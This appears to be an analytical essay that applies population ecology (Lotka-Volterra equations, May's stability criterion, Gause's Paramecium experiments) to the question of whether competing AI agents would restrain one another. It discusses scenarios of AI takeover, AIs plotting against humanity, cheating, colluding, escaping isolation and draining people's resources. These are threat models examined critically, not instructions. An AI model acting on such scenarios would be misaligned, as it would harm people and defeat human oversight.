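# What Predator-Prey Ecology Says About Competitive Checks Among AI Agents

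## The claim that rival AIs will keep one another in check

Ecologists think predators and competitors for food are part of what stops any one species from crowding out the rest. Several writers have applied this idea to artificial intelligence. They argue that if many AI systems pursue different ends, each will get in the way of the others, and no single one will go far enough to endanger everybody.

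These writers are describing a competitive check, a limit that other agents' actions place on what one AI agent can do or acquire. Some expect such checks to arise more or less by themselves, as foxes turn up where there are rabbits, while others think people will have to build them.

An AI agent is an AI model running with tools and a goal, able to take many steps on its own. An agent booking a trip can search the web, compare prices, fill in a form, notice that the payment failed and try again. Models differ from one another in their weights, the learned numbers that define them. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough computers can start one agent from it or ten thousand. Copies with the same weights behave similarly in similar circumstances, though they may have different instructions and encounter different events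 once they are running.

### Populations and what limits them

A population is a group of organisms of one kind in one place, such as the rabbits on an island. While rabbits are few and grass is plentiful, their numbers grow fast. As they multiply, each rabbit finds less to eat, has fewer young and is more likely to starve. Ecologists call this density dependence, meaning that a population's size affects its growth rate. The island's carrying capacity for rabbits is the number at which the shortage of grass stops the population from growing. The rabbits' niche is the resources and conditions they need, such as grass and dry soil for burrows, together with the rabbits' own effect on these, which can be considerable on a small island.

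Rabbits and hares that live on the same island and eat the same grass are in competition, since each population leaves less food for the other. In predation, one population lives by eating another, as foxes eat rabbits. When there are more rabbits, the number of foxes grows. The foxes then reduce the number of rabbits, and foxes starve as a result. Ecologists have described this loop in equations since the 1920s.

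When people say that such a system is "in balance", they may mean persistence or equilibrium stability. Persistence means that every population survives over a stated period, whether or not its numbers are steady. Equilibrium stability means that the populations tend to return to their former numbers after a small disturbance. Foxes and rabbits might persist for a century even though their numbers swing widely. Or the island might return to 200 rabbits and ten foxes after every mild winter, then lose all its foxes in a hard one. Someone who expects a balance among AIs should say which kind they expect and over what period.

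Ecological vocabulary fits AI imperfectly. A population could be all the running agents built on one model. A birth is the start of a new copy, and a death comes when somebody switches an agent off or the money to run it runs out. Chips, electricity and money set the carrying capacity, which rises whenever a company opens another data center. Predation is harder to picture than competition for computing time, because programs do not eat one another. The nearest equivalent would be an agent that seizes the computers another runs on, or that sustains itself by getting others shut down. Some researchers think the fit is good enough to work with, and *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derived indicators of AI risk from population and ecosystem models. How far AI systems can evolve as organisms do is in dispute.

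### The case for rivalry

The novelist Neal Stephenson takes the comparison with nature most literally. In 2025 he told a private gathering in New Zealand that he drew some hope from the natural world, where competition keeps any one species from complete dominance. In *Remarks on AI from NZ*, he wrote that even *Tyrannosaurus rex* had to worry about the horns of *Triceratops*, and probably about parasites, infections and shortages. He would therefore train AIs to fight other AIs. Given the time and the knowledge, he would build some solely to prey on existing models by feeding them false data, cutting their power or discouraging their investors. He sees the alternative as raising a possible superpredator in a sealed dish with its every need met. He offered these ideas to start a conversation and disclaimed any authority on the subject.

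David Brin, a science fiction writer with a doctorate in physics, has worked out the idea in far more detail and calls it reciprocal accountability. Brin (2025) starts from the premise that everyone is deluded to some degree. People are poor at catching their own errors, but their rivals catch them eagerly, and Brin thinks markets, democracy, science, courts and sports all depend on this. In *The Future Is Not Determined by AI's Capabilities*, Brin (2026) calls reciprocal competition the only method that ever tamed human predators.

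In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) sets three conditions for AIs to keep one another in check. The most powerful AIs must be separate individuals, because systems that all answer to one corporation or government can't be real rivals. They must gain something by exposing a rival's faults, and he suggests memory, processor space or access to resources in the physical world. Those that grow and behave well may reproduce by dividing into smaller AIs of a size that can still compete fairly. He admits that this last part could be tricky.

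On a podcast from the engineering company Jacobs, also in 2023, Brin described how the reward might work. An AI that uncovered another AI's plot against humanity would receive a huge amount of supercomputer time, which it would use to look for more plotters. He compared this to the way a person attacked by a clever, predatory lawyer hires another lawyer. He thinks people will need AIs in that role because no human is fast enough to see through an AI's schemes.

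Ecologists would call the supercomputer ration a numerical response, the growth of a predator population that results from eating more prey. More plotters would mean more hunters, which is what Brin wants. But hunters that depend on catching plotters would receive less of the ration when plotters are scarce. That would give them a reason to accuse the innocent, or to leave a few of the guilty to catch later, so somebody would have to check their accusations. Brin himself expects AIs to cheat, and calls cheating a law of nature.

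Brin (2024), in *Contemplating life*, also compares AI with an ecosystem, one that runs on electricity instead of sunlight. Simple algorithms drift on the web like plankton, and others resemble predators or parasites. He means the comparison largely as a warning, because natural life is often bloody and its history includes mass extinctions. By August 2026 he was arguing, in *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion* (Brin, 2026), that competition under well-defined incentives was the only route to a soft landing he could conceive of, and that otherwise agents would evolve by competitive predation, as organic life did. In the title he complains that no one is breeding "dogs" to hold off the "wolves". Although the two novelists sound alike, Brin fears that AI will become more like a wild ecosystem, which is what Stephenson would like.

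Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, argues that fear might keep rival AIs in check. *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, published on his blog Continuations (2025), responds to a proposal for a crash program, like the Manhattan Project, to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Wenger replies that the world avoided nuclear war because two powers had the bomb, so an attack by either would have been suicidal. Many superintelligences might be in the same position. Each would expect the others to notice and destroy it if it tried to dominate. It would therefore stay "dark" by not gathering enough resources to attract attention, much as civilizations in Liu Cixin's *Three Body Problem* novels hide from stronger ones.

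The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the AIs' characters. They could be indifferent to people and still keep one another small. But it works only if rivals can see a growing AI in time, can destroy it, and prefer attacking it to bargaining with it. Nuclear deterrence also depended on each side being able to hit back after a first strike. A superintelligence that could disable all its rivals in one move would have a reason to act early, before one of them did the same. Wenger finds the prospect of many ASIs only "somewhat reassuring". He grants that such a world could turn out badly in many ways, and that a group of ASIs might gang up on humanity.

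Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave his bluntest version of this claim in a January 2024 interview with TIME, while defending the open release of AI models, which lets anyone run and modify them. He said openness speeds up progress, so that well-meaning people stay ahead of the others, and "then it's my good AI against your bad AI." If an AI behaves badly, by accident or by design, he said, "you'll have smarter, good AIs taking them down", as police or armies do. Some years earlier, in an online debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, he had argued that a machine built solely to neutralize a dangerous one will win, given similar computing resources, because specialists beat generalists. His argument depends heavily on that condition about resources.

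The TIME interviewer objected that police and armies hold a monopoly on force, which nobody would hold in a world of open models. LeCun answered that American police have a legal monopoly too, but many Americans still own extremely powerful weapons. That is true, but it does little to help his case, because he went on to say that he considers those weapons a much bigger danger to Americans than AI. If good AIs checked bad ones the way police check armed Americans, they would catch some offenders afterward, but a great deal of harm would still happen.

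There is also a political argument for having many AIs. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) contrasts a single, supremely powerful AI with a "plural" world in which nearly everyone has access to strong models and safety comes partly from "the checks and balances of distributed capabilities". Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world but still prefers it because he thinks history gives little reason to trust concentrated power. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun likewise warned against leaving everyone's information in the hands of a few companies. This argument may be persuasive, but it doesn't establish that rival AIs would restrain one another, because it concerns the danger of concentrated control and not how AIs would behave if there were many of them.

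### Three different promises

"AIs will keep one another in check" can mean three things. The first is that no AI takes over, meaning that no single system, or group acting as one, gains control of the rest and of human affairs. The second is that many different AI populations persist side by side. The third is that humans are protected, keeping their safety, their resources and some say over their own lives. Advocates tend to switch between these meanings. Wenger's deterrence argument is about takeover. Stephenson's diverse ecosystem is about persistence, with the hope that it also brings a good outcome for people. LeCun promises protection, but his version requires some AI populations not to persist, because the good ones are supposed to eliminate the bad.

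Two AI populations can keep each other in check, and both persist, without protecting people. Suppose a region has 100 units of electricity. People use 60, and two AI populations, A and B, use 20 each. Whenever one gets more than a unit or so ahead, the other outbids it or disrupts its machines until they are level again. Neither intervenes when the other takes a unit from people, as long as it can take one as well. Each takes two units a year from people. After twelve years, A and B have 44 units each and people have 12.

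The competitive check between A and B has held throughout. Neither population has overcome the other, and if A lost a few units by accident, the two would soon be level again. But people have lost four-fifths of their electricity. Similarly, where foxes and stoats both hunt rabbits, each predator may hold down the other's numbers, but both still eat rabbits. To protect people in the example, something would have to make A worse off for taking from them, for instance a reward to B for stopping it. Rivalry alone does not provide such a reward, though Brin's scheme includes one of roughly this kind.

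Stephenson came close to this point in the discussion after his talk, when he brought up the mites that live at the base of human eyelashes, eating dead skin, unaware that humans exist. He suggested that people might end up like that, thriving on the by-products of vastly more powerful AIs. He presented this as a tolerable future, and maybe it is. But the mites are comfortable only as long as their hosts have no reason to get rid of them, whether or not the hosts compete with one another.

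The persistence of rival AIs does not rule out takeover, either. Crows and sparrows persist in a world that humans dominate, and an AI population with nine-tenths of all computing power could leave dozens of small rivals running because they posed no threat.

### Referees, and keeping rivals apart

Brin's examples of successful rivalry come from human institutions, which differ from food webs in important ways. Two lawyers may fight hard, but a judge presides over both, and neither may destroy the other's property to win. When one shop undercuts another, customers gain because they choose where to buy and the law forbids the shops to fix prices together. Such checks last as long as somebody enforces the rules. Prey cannot choose their predators, and a fox that limits the number of rabbits by eating them isn't trying to protect the grass. No authority punishes the fox if it switches to lambs.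 Checks among species last as long as feeding and breeding happen to sustain them. People also start out roughly equal, at least in that no lawyer can quickly multiply into a thousand.

Brin accepts most of this. When a reader of his blog remarked in 2023 that competitive games need rules and referees, he agreed "at all levels". In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, Brin (2026) goes further and says that some entity has to make the regulations, because every competitive system quickly dissolves without them. For AIs he imagines an "overmind" that supervises the competitors lightly and otherwise leaves them alone. He thinks powerful AIs will accept it because they will notice how much more open competition has achieved than rule from the top, and because an apparently empty universe may suggest to them that civilizations under a single controller stagnate. The check would then depend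 partly on the good sense of the systems it is supposed to restrain.

In the same essay, Brin concedes that AIs might find it "problematic" to keep independent units separate enough to truly compete, though they will readily grasp the idea of separating, since they can do it whenever they wish. Human rivals stay separate without trying, because each has one body and one brain and bears the consequences of their own mistakes. In a May 2026 comment on a post by Brin (2026), in *AIlien Minds*, a reader named Duncan Cairncross asked what "individual" could mean for an AI that does not run on its own hardware, and whether Brin's remedies would still work if it meant nothing. Two agents with the same weights may share every blind spot, and it is not obvious what either would gain by informing on the other.

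Different models might also cooperate. *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt from Brin's 2026 book in Metro Silicon Valley, quotes the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who expects millions of agents and thinks that at some point they will start to work together, with different users' agents combining to solve a new problem. Schmidt was describing something useful, but it is a problem for a system that depends on agents to expose one another, because the habits that help them work together could make them less likely to report each other.

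Brin has offered two responses. In the Jacobs interview, he called for research into "cell walls" around AIs, so that each would treat its own interest as distinct from the others', and complained that the field was ignoring the question. He also wants AIs to have positive reasons to remain individuals. In the May 2026 post, he argued that locking each AI into its own machine would not be enough, because isolation rewards escape. He expects some AIs to escape eventually and all later AIs to descend from them.

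## What population models predict about competition and predation

LeCun expects a machine built to neutralize a dangerous AI to win if the two have similar computing resources. How similar they must be is a quantitative question, and ecologists have equations for the corresponding question about animals. Alfred Lotka in the United States and Vito Volterra in Italy independently derived the basic ones in the 1920s. The equations ignore almost everything about real rabbits and foxes, but they show which quantities determine whether one population can limit another, and roughly at what point it no longer can.

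### Two populations that share a resource

Start with rabbits alone on an island. If N is the number of rabbits and K is the island's carrying capacity, the usual equation for their growth is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The left side is the speed at which the number changes. On the right, r is the growth rate per rabbit when there is no crowding. The bracket is close to 1 while rabbits are few and falls to zero as N reaches K, which is density dependence in its simplest form. To add hares that eat the same grass, call the rabbits population 1 and the hares population 2:

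dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much one more hare slows the rabbits' growth, compared with one more rabbit. A value of 0.5 means two extra hares slow it as much as one extra rabbit would. The coefficient α₂₁ measures how much one more rabbit slows the hares' growth, compared with one more hare.

To find out whether both can stay, suppose hares have filled the island and a few rabbits land. Then N₂ equals K₂, N₁ is almost zero, and the rabbits' bracket comes to 1 − α₁₂K₂/K₁. The rabbits increase if that is positive, which means that K₁/K₂ must be greater than α₁₂. The same reasoning for a few hares on an island full of rabbits requires K₁/K₂ to be less than 1/α₂₁. Each population can therefore recover from near-extinction when

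α₁₂ < K₁/K₂ < 1/α₂₁

Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024) derive a more general version of this condition in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, showing that two species coexist stably if each can invade a habitat that the other has filled. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in the condition as written here, so with the capacities fixed, breeding faster brings the result sooner but does not change which species wins.

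When both coefficients are 0.5, the two populations coexist only if the ratio of their capacities lies between 0.5 and 2. Setting both brackets to zero gives their equilibrium numbers, N₁ = (K₁ − α₁₂K₂)/(1 − α₁₂α₂₁) and N₂ = (K₂ − α₂₁K₁)/(1 − α₁₂α₂₁). The following results assume that the hares' capacity is 100.

| Rabbits' capacity | Rabbits at equilibrium | Hares at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 100 |
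| 60 | 13 | 93 |
| 100 | 67 | 67 |
| 150 | 133 | 33 |
| 190 | 187 | 7 |
| 210 | 210 | 0 |

With equal capacities, each population holds the other to two-thirds of the number it would reach alone. As the rabbits' capacity grows, the hares dwindle, and once it passes 200, twice the hares' capacity, the rabbits eliminate them. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, the elimination of one population by another that depends on the same limiting resource. A rival can stop being much of a check long before it disappears. At a capacity of 190, both populations persist, but the rabbits number 187, only 3 fewer than they would reach without hares.

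Cui and colleagues also show where the coefficients come from, using a model by the ecologist Robert MacArthur in which populations affect one another only by eating the same foods. The coefficient then depends on the overlap between what one population needs and what the other consumes. Capacity depends partly on upkeep, so a population that can live on less gains capacity even if the overlap stays the same. An AI population that could cover its running costs at lower prices would gain on its rivals in this way. But if an improvement only halved the computing power that each copy used, there would be twice as many copies, each taking half as much from the rival, and the competition would not change. So a jump in the number of copies does not by itself show that one population is about to exclude another.

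As the coefficients approach 1, the range of capacity ratios that allows coexistence narrows. At 0.9, the ratio must lie between 0.9 and 1.11. At 0.99, it must lie between 0.99 and 1.01, so a population with a capacity little more than 1% larger excludes the other. Coefficients near 1 describe populations that need the same things in the same proportions. Two AI populations built on slightly different versions of one model, renting the same chips and selling to the same customers, would probably have coefficients near 1, so to coexist they would need practically equal resources, not just similar ones.

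At exactly 1, with equal capacities, any mixture of rabbits and hares that adds up to K stays as it is. Nothing restores the old mixture after a disturbance, so chance births and deaths eventually eliminate one population. *Different but equal*, a critique of ecological theories that assume perfect equality, calls it highly improbable and highly fragile, because all the differences between two species would have to cancel out exactly. Above 1, each population harms the other more than it harms itself, and if their capacities are similar, whichever is established first keeps the other out. A newcomer might still succeed by arriving in large numbers.

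Exclusion can also be very slow. Suppose the coefficients are 1 and the rabbits' capacity is 1% greater than the hares'. Once the rabbits have filled the island, the hares' bracket is 1 − 1.01, so the hares decline at a hundredth of their maximum growth rate. Their number therefore takes a hundred times as long to halve as it would take to double on an empty island. If hares could double in a year, halving would take a century, and anyone who watched for only a decade would think the two populations were coexisting stably. For programs that could double in an hour, halving would take about four days.

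### Predators that multiply

The original predator-prey equations contain no carrying capacity. Only the predators limit the prey:

dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = eaNP − mP

Here N is the number of prey and P the number of predators. The attack rate a is the fraction of the prey that one predator catches per unit of time, e is the number of new predators produced per prey eaten, and m is the predators' death rate. At equilibrium neither number changes, so the second equation gives N = m/(ea) and the first gives P = r/a. On an island where r is 0.5, a is 0.05 and m is 0.2 per month, and where foxes produce one new fox for every 50 rabbits they eat (so e is 0.02), the equilibrium is 200 rabbits and ten foxes. The rabbits add 100 a month, and the ten foxes eat ten each.

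The prey's growth rate r does not appear in the formula for the equilibrium number of prey. If the rabbits bred twice as fast, the island would still have 200 of them at equilibrium, but it would have 20 foxes instead of 10. The foxes would eat all the additional rabbits and produce more foxes, an effect represented by the numerical response term, eaNP.

If predators do not multiply as they catch prey, their original number limits how much prey growth they can check. If the number of foxes stays at ten and the rabbits breed twice as fast, the rabbit population doubles about every six weeks without limit. A fixed number of hunters can reduce or even wipe out slow-breeding prey, because the prey decline whenever their growth rate, r, is less than aP, the attack rate times the number of predators. If r is greater than aP, the hunters cannot stop the prey from multiplying. The police in LeCun's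 comparison are closer to a fixed force than to foxes, because catching a criminal does not produce another officer unless someone votes for a larger budget.

Brin's ration of supercomputer time would let the hunters multiply, but in this model, predators that depend entirely on their catch never eliminate their prey. Foxes that eat only rabbits starve as rabbits become scarce, so some rabbits survive. Better hunting or a larger reward per catch lowers the number of prey left at equilibrium, but not to zero. For dangerous AI agents, the acceptable number may well be zero. Hunters who draw a salary whether or not they catch anything could eliminate them, although the number of hunters would not grow automatically with the number of dangerous agents. A scheme would probably need both a salary and a reward per catch.

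### Why the cycles never settle

The two populations are rarely at equilibrium, because the foxes respond late. They keep multiplying after the rabbits have begun to decline, and they starve only once rabbits are scarce. The rabbits then recover and the cycle starts again. On this island, each cycle takes about 20 months when the swings are small.

There is no tendency for the swings to die down or to grow. The reason is that the quantity

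eaN − m ln N + aP − r ln P

stays constant as the two populations change, where ln is the natural logarithm. (Differentiate it, substitute the two equations, and all the terms cancel.) Each pair of starting numbers fixes a value for this quantity and with it a closed loop, which the populations follow forever. A hard winter moves them to a different loop, and they stay on that one instead. Ecologists call this neutral stability. Chen, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Stability of Ecological Systems*, use the term marginally stable for an equilibrium of this sort, near which a system remains without ever being drawn back to it.

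How much this matters depends on the size of the loop. If the island has ten foxes and 400 rabbits, the rabbits later fall as low as 81. With ten foxes and 800 rabbits, they fall to 16. With ten foxes and 1,600 rabbits, they fall to about half a rabbit, so on a real island the rabbits would die out, and then the foxes. Both populations always survive in the equations only because the equations allow fractions of an animal. Any accident can shift the populations to a wider loop, and nothing narrows it again, so a check of this kind would not last.

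### Self-limitation and the paradox of enrichment

Real rabbits run short of grass, so a better equation for them includes their carrying capacity:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − aNP

When rabbits rise above their equilibrium number, crowding now slows their growth before the foxes have caught up, so each swing is smaller than the last and the populations approach equilibrium. The system therefore has equilibrium stability as well as persistence. If K is 1,000, the island settles at 200 rabbits and eight foxes, so the foxes still keep the rabbits at a fifth of what the grass could support.

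The foxes can lose control of the rabbit population if the rabbits become harder to catch, even if the rabbits breed no faster and never attack the foxes. Halving the attack rate a doubles the rabbits at equilibrium to 400. Cutting it to a fifth of its original value raises them to 1,000, which is the carrying capacity. At that point the foxes cannot catch enough food to replace themselves, even on an island full of rabbits, and they die out.

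A fox's appetite is also limited, but in the equations so far, a fox surrounded by ten times as many rabbits eats ten times as many. If each catch takes a handling time h, one fox eats aN/(1 + ahN) rabbits a month, which levels off at 1/h as the number of rabbits grows. With a limit of 20 a month, and a raised to 0.1 so that the equilibrium is again 200 rabbits, the equilibrium is stable only if K is less than 600. In general, K must be less than 1/(ah), the number of prey at which a predator eats half its maximum, plus twice the equilibrium number of prey.

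Above that value, the populations cycle, and the cycles get wider as K increases. When foxes are nearly full, every additional rabbit makes it less likely that any particular rabbit gets eaten, so growth in the rabbit population speeds up further growth. Meanwhile, the foxes breed as fast as they can. By the time they catch up, there are too many for the rabbits to support, and they eat almost all the rabbits. Michael Rosenzweig, in *Paradox of enrichment* (1971), examined six predator-prey models and found that increasing the supply of limiting nutrients or energy tended to destroy the steady state in all of them. He warned that people who enrich an ecosystem to get more food from it might lose the species they wanted.

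AI agents that investigate other agents would also have a handling time, since each case takes some work. Giving every agent more chips could therefore weaken the investigators' control over the others, even though the investigators would have more chips too. That depends on how general Rosenzweig's effect is, and it does not seem very general. *The stability of ecosystems* (Roy and Chattopadhyay, 2007) reviewed the research and found that most experiments had not shown the effect.

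Their review also describes several changes to the models that remove it. Predators may die faster when they are crowded. Prey may grow defenses when predators are nearby. Populations in different patches may rise and fall at different times, so a crash in one patch does not mean a crash in all. Inedible prey may use up nutrients that would otherwise produce a boom in edible prey. Some prey may have a refuge, a place or state in which predators cannot catch them. The hidden prey then keep replenishing the exposed ones, so predators cannot eat them all.

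On the island, a refuge saves the rabbits, which also saves the foxes that eat them. But a refuge may be harmful when the goal is protection from the prey. If the prey were malicious agents and the refuge were computers that no investigator could inspect, the refuge would keep the malicious population alive.

### Many populations at once

Stephenson hopes for a diverse ecosystem of AIs, but more diversity may not make an ecosystem more stable. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, gave a mathematical argument against the view that intricacy helps keep ecosystems stable. According to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026), ecologists in the early 1970s generally held that view and thought it explained why ecosystems are intricate.

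May did not write equations for particular species. He supposed that S species are at equilibrium, whatever the equations may be, and asked what follows a small disturbance. Near equilibrium, the effect of each species on each other one comes down to a single number. May filled in these numbers at random. Any one species affects any other with probability C, which he called the connectance, and the strength of the effect is a random number that averages zero and has a typical size σ (its standard deviation). Each species also limits itself, so that alone it would return to equilibrium at rate 1. For large S, the system is almost certainly stable if

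σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1.

In a system of 100 species with a connectance of 0.1, about ten others affect each species. The square root of 10 is 3.16, so the system is stable only if σ is below 1/3.16, or 0.316. This means typical interactions can be at most about a third as strong as a species' own self-limitation. The square root arises because each species receives about SC disturbances, some pushing it up and some down, and random pushes partly cancel. Their total grows as √(SC), and self-limitation has to outweigh it. If σ is 0.4, a system of 60 species is stable, but adding 40 more at the same connectance and σ makes it unstable.

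An unstable system in this sense may lose species or only fluctuate, so May's result about equilibrium stability doesn't settle whether species persist. Species-rich ecosystems do exist, and May thought they must have particular structures that random ones lack. He urged ecologists to look for nature's "devious strategies". One candidate was a division into blocks of interacting species. In simulations he cited, communities of 12 species with 15% connectance were essentially never stable, but when the same links joined species only within three separate groups of four, 35% of the communities were stable.

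*Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (2026), named after May's paper, describes decades of objections that more realistic structure would make large systems stable. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2012) calculated how much one kind of structure helps. They kept May's random strengths but gave the two links in each pair opposite signs, so that whenever one species gains from another, the other loses. With σ at 0.5 and C at 0.1, the stability criterion fails at 41 species in May's model, at 303 with only predator-prey pairs, and at 15 if the two effects in each pair always have the same sign, as in an equal mixture of competition and mutual benefit.

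The signs matter because of feedback. If rabbits increase, foxes increase, and the additional foxes bring the rabbits down, so the link opposes the original change. If rabbits increase at the expense of hares, there are fewer hares to hold the rabbits back, so the link amplifies the change. Systems made up entirely of competitors were about as unstable as the mixture. This is a problem for the idea of AIs checking one another by competing for chips and customers, because in these models competition makes a large system less stable. AIs that gained by catching others would have a stabilizing link with them, like the one between foxes and rabbits.

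Other structure helped less than ecologists had expected. Food webs in nature are not random collections of predator-prey pairs. Big animals tend to eat smaller ones, for instance, and most predators take prey within a limited range. When Allesina and Tang imposed such patterns, the largest system with at least an even chance of stability fell from 314 species to 298 with one standard pattern and to 149 with another. Both are still well above the 50 species for random links in the same simulations.

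Allesina and Tang also disputed a well-known 1998 argument by Kevin McCann, Alan Hastings and Gary Huxel that many weak feeding links help a food web persist by damping the swings that strong links produce. Allesina and Tang found that weak links made large predator-prey systems less stable when the overall variance of link strengths stayed the same, because weakly coupled predators do little to oppose changes in their prey. The two results do not directly conflict. McCann and his colleagues studied how close each population comes to zero in small food webs whose numbers fluctuate, while Allesina and Tang studied the return to equilibrium after a small disturbance. Allesina and Tang accept that weak links predominate in natural food webs, which do seem to persist, and suggest that weak links and food-web structure may be stabilizing in combination even though each is destabilizing alone.

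Self-limitation is harder to do without. Chen and colleagues describe work in which models of real food webs became stable only when most of the species strongly limited their own growth. They also report that delays between a change and the response to it tend to destabilize large systems. If an AI population doubled in days, a court or regulator that needed months to act against it would introduce a long delay, even if it acted correctly every time.

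### Coexistence that the equations forbid

When the competition equations are extended to more than two species, they generally allow at most as many species to coexist at a stable equilibrium as there are limiting resources. Yet a lake may contain dozens of species of phytoplankton, tiny floating organisms that live by photosynthesis, all of which need light and the same few nutrients. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked how this was possible. Because the water is well mixed, with no obvious separate places to live, and the summer shortage of nutrients ought to make competition severe, one species should have eliminated the rest.

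Hutchinson noted that the exclusion principle follows mathematically from its assumptions. If plankton violate it, at least one assumption must be false for plankton, and the obvious candidate was the assumption of equilibrium. *Why plankton communities have no equilibrium* (2003), a review of the proposed solutions, describes the paradox as one of the ideas that have prompted the most research in aquatic ecology. Exclusion takes time, particularly between similar species. If a species that could double every day has a 1% disadvantage of the kind described above, its numbers take about 100 days to halve. The seasons may change before then and favor another species.

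Saima Sidik's *Why Are There So Many Kinds of Phytoplankton?* reports a quite different answer, that the cells may be too far apart to compete. They are thinly spread relative to their size, each takes up only the nutrients next to it, and they do not move easily through the water. If so, a lake that looks to a person like one well-mixed habitat is not one for a single cell.

Changing seasons do not guarantee coexistence, however. If the warm months favor one species slightly more than the cold months favor its rival, the rival still loses in the end. Peter Chesson's *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000) distinguishes equalizing mechanisms, which reduce the average difference in fitness between species, from stabilizing mechanisms, which make each species limit itself more than it limits the others, so that a species does better when it is rare. Without a stabilizing mechanism,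 equalizing ones only slow the loss of species.

The condition α₁₂ < K₁/K₂ < 1/α₂₁ shows both mechanisms. An equalizing mechanism moves the ratio of capacities toward 1, while a stabilizing mechanism lowers the coefficients, which widens the range of ratios that satisfy the condition. When both coefficients are 1, no ratio satisfies it, even if the capacities are equal.

If a government gave every AI company the same number of chips once, that would be equalizing, but the companies would soon start to diverge. A rule that took chips from the leading company every year and gave them to the smallest would be stabilizing, because being small would bring an advantage. Separate markets would also be stabilizing, for example if one population of agents did mostly legal work and another mostly chemistry. But agents that do different work and rarely meet are also poorly placed to restrain one another,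 because low competition coefficients let both populations persist by making each a weaker limit on the other.

Some species coexist by saving up the gains from good years. *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* lists this storage effect among the stabilizing mechanisms that let more species coexist than the exclusion principle allows. A desert plant whose seeds survive for years in the soil can lose nearly all its seedlings in a drought and still recover when rain comes, if its competitors do better in dry years than in wet ones. An AI model's stored weights are a little like these seeds, because a model that has lost all its users can stay on a disk at almost no cost until someone runs it again. Storage makes complete extinction less likely, but a model can't act as a check on other agents while it isn't running.

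The standard test for coexistence in Chesson's theory, used above for the rabbits and hares, is whether a species recovers after being reduced to a few individuals while the others remain at their usual numbers. Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, consider the theory one of the leading frameworks in ecology but warn that it works best with a single limiting factor and usually cannot handle complicated dynamics or very large numbers of species. They also reject the claim that reducing competition between species, relative to competition within them, always increases stabilization. The simple inequality is a good guide for two populations but a much poorer one for a market with dozens.

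### Conditions for a lasting check

In these models, whether a check lasts depends on the following conditions, some of which apply only to competition and others only to predation.

- Each competitor limits itself more than it limits its rivals, usually because their niches differ. The niches must still overlap, or there is no check.
- No competitor's relative capacity grows beyond the range that the overlap allows. With coefficients of 0.5 a competitor can have up to twice its rival's capacity, and with near-identical rivals it can have almost no lead at all.
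- A population that has become rare can recover. An Allee effect, a rise in growth per individual as a population grows, can prevent this by creating a minimum size for survival, and at least one model of AI populations includes such an effect.
- Predators increase when their prey do, without a long delay, and can catch enough prey to replace themselves.
- Prey have some limit besides predation, or a refuge, and resources are not so rich that predators with full stomachs lose control of them.
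- Where there are many populations, the links between them are few or weak compared with self-limitation, or else most links are between predator and prey.
- The quantities in the equations change slowly compared with the time the check takes to work. All the equations above treat growth rates, attack rates and competition coefficients as constants, and Cui and colleagues explicitly restrict their lectures to periods too short for new species to evolve. Rabbits rarely become five times harder to catch within the lifetime of a fox. For AI agents that can rewrite their own tools, the assumption needs evidence.

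## Laboratory experiments on competitors, predators and prey

Unlike real populations, the rabbits and foxes in the equations cannot evolve, and they can recover even after their numbers fall below one. To find out how much this matters, ecologists have tested the predictions in the laboratory on organisms that breed within hours or days, which lets them follow hundreds of generations in a year.

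### Competitors in a test tube

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Moscow biologist G. F. Gause described what happened when two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria, had to share their food. He put 20 of the larger *P. caudatum* and 20 of the smaller *P. aurelia* into each of three tubes holding 5 cubic centimeters of salt solution, and kept each species alone in other tubes. Every day for 25 days, he spun the tubes in a centrifuge, drew off the old liquid and added a standard dose of bacteria, which could not multiply in the solution.

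Each species grew to a steady level when kept alone. When they were kept together, both grew until about the eighth day, by which time they were using all the food. *P. caudatum* then dwindled while *P. aurelia* took over its share. Further runs in an improved solution had the same result, and Gause reported that one species always displaced the other completely. *Stylonychia pustulata*, a more distant relative, lost to both.

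The competition equations alone do not explain this winner. Gause compared total volumes because the species differ in size. In the improved solution, *P. aurelia* could reach 105 units when grown alone and *P. caudatum* 64. He inferred that a unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, but that figure is just 105 divided by 64. When the competition coefficients are calculated from these maximum volumes, the two sides of the coexistence condition are exactly equal, so the equations do not predict a winner.

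Gause found that his own sampling method had decided the contest. Each day he removed a tenth of the culture to count it and then destroyed the sample. *P. aurelia* bred faster, so it replaced more of what was lost. In the equations, steady removal at a rate m lowers a population's capacity from K to K(1 − m/r), where r is its growth rate, so a slow breeder loses a larger share than a fast one. With his growth rates of 1.12 and 0.79 a day, removing a tenth a day lowers the capacity of *P. aurelia* by about 9% and that of *P. caudatum* by about 13%. Breeding speed can therefore decide a contest if something regularly kills the same share of both populations. A rule that shut down a tenth of all AI agents every day, whatever they were doing, would favor the ones that copied themselves fastest.

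The winner depended on the conditions. When Gause left out one species of bacterium whose waste products held *P. caudatum* back, *P. caudatum* bred faster than *P. aurelia*, which was better at tolerating waste in general. In a thin oat broth, each *Stylonychia mytilus* took up the room of 5.5 *Paramecium*, while each *Paramecium* took up the room of only 0.12 *Stylonychia*. In a thicker broth with wild bacteria, the advantage reversed, and *Stylonychia* had almost no effect on *Paramecium*. A competition coefficient measured in one environment may therefore be a poor predictor of competition in another.

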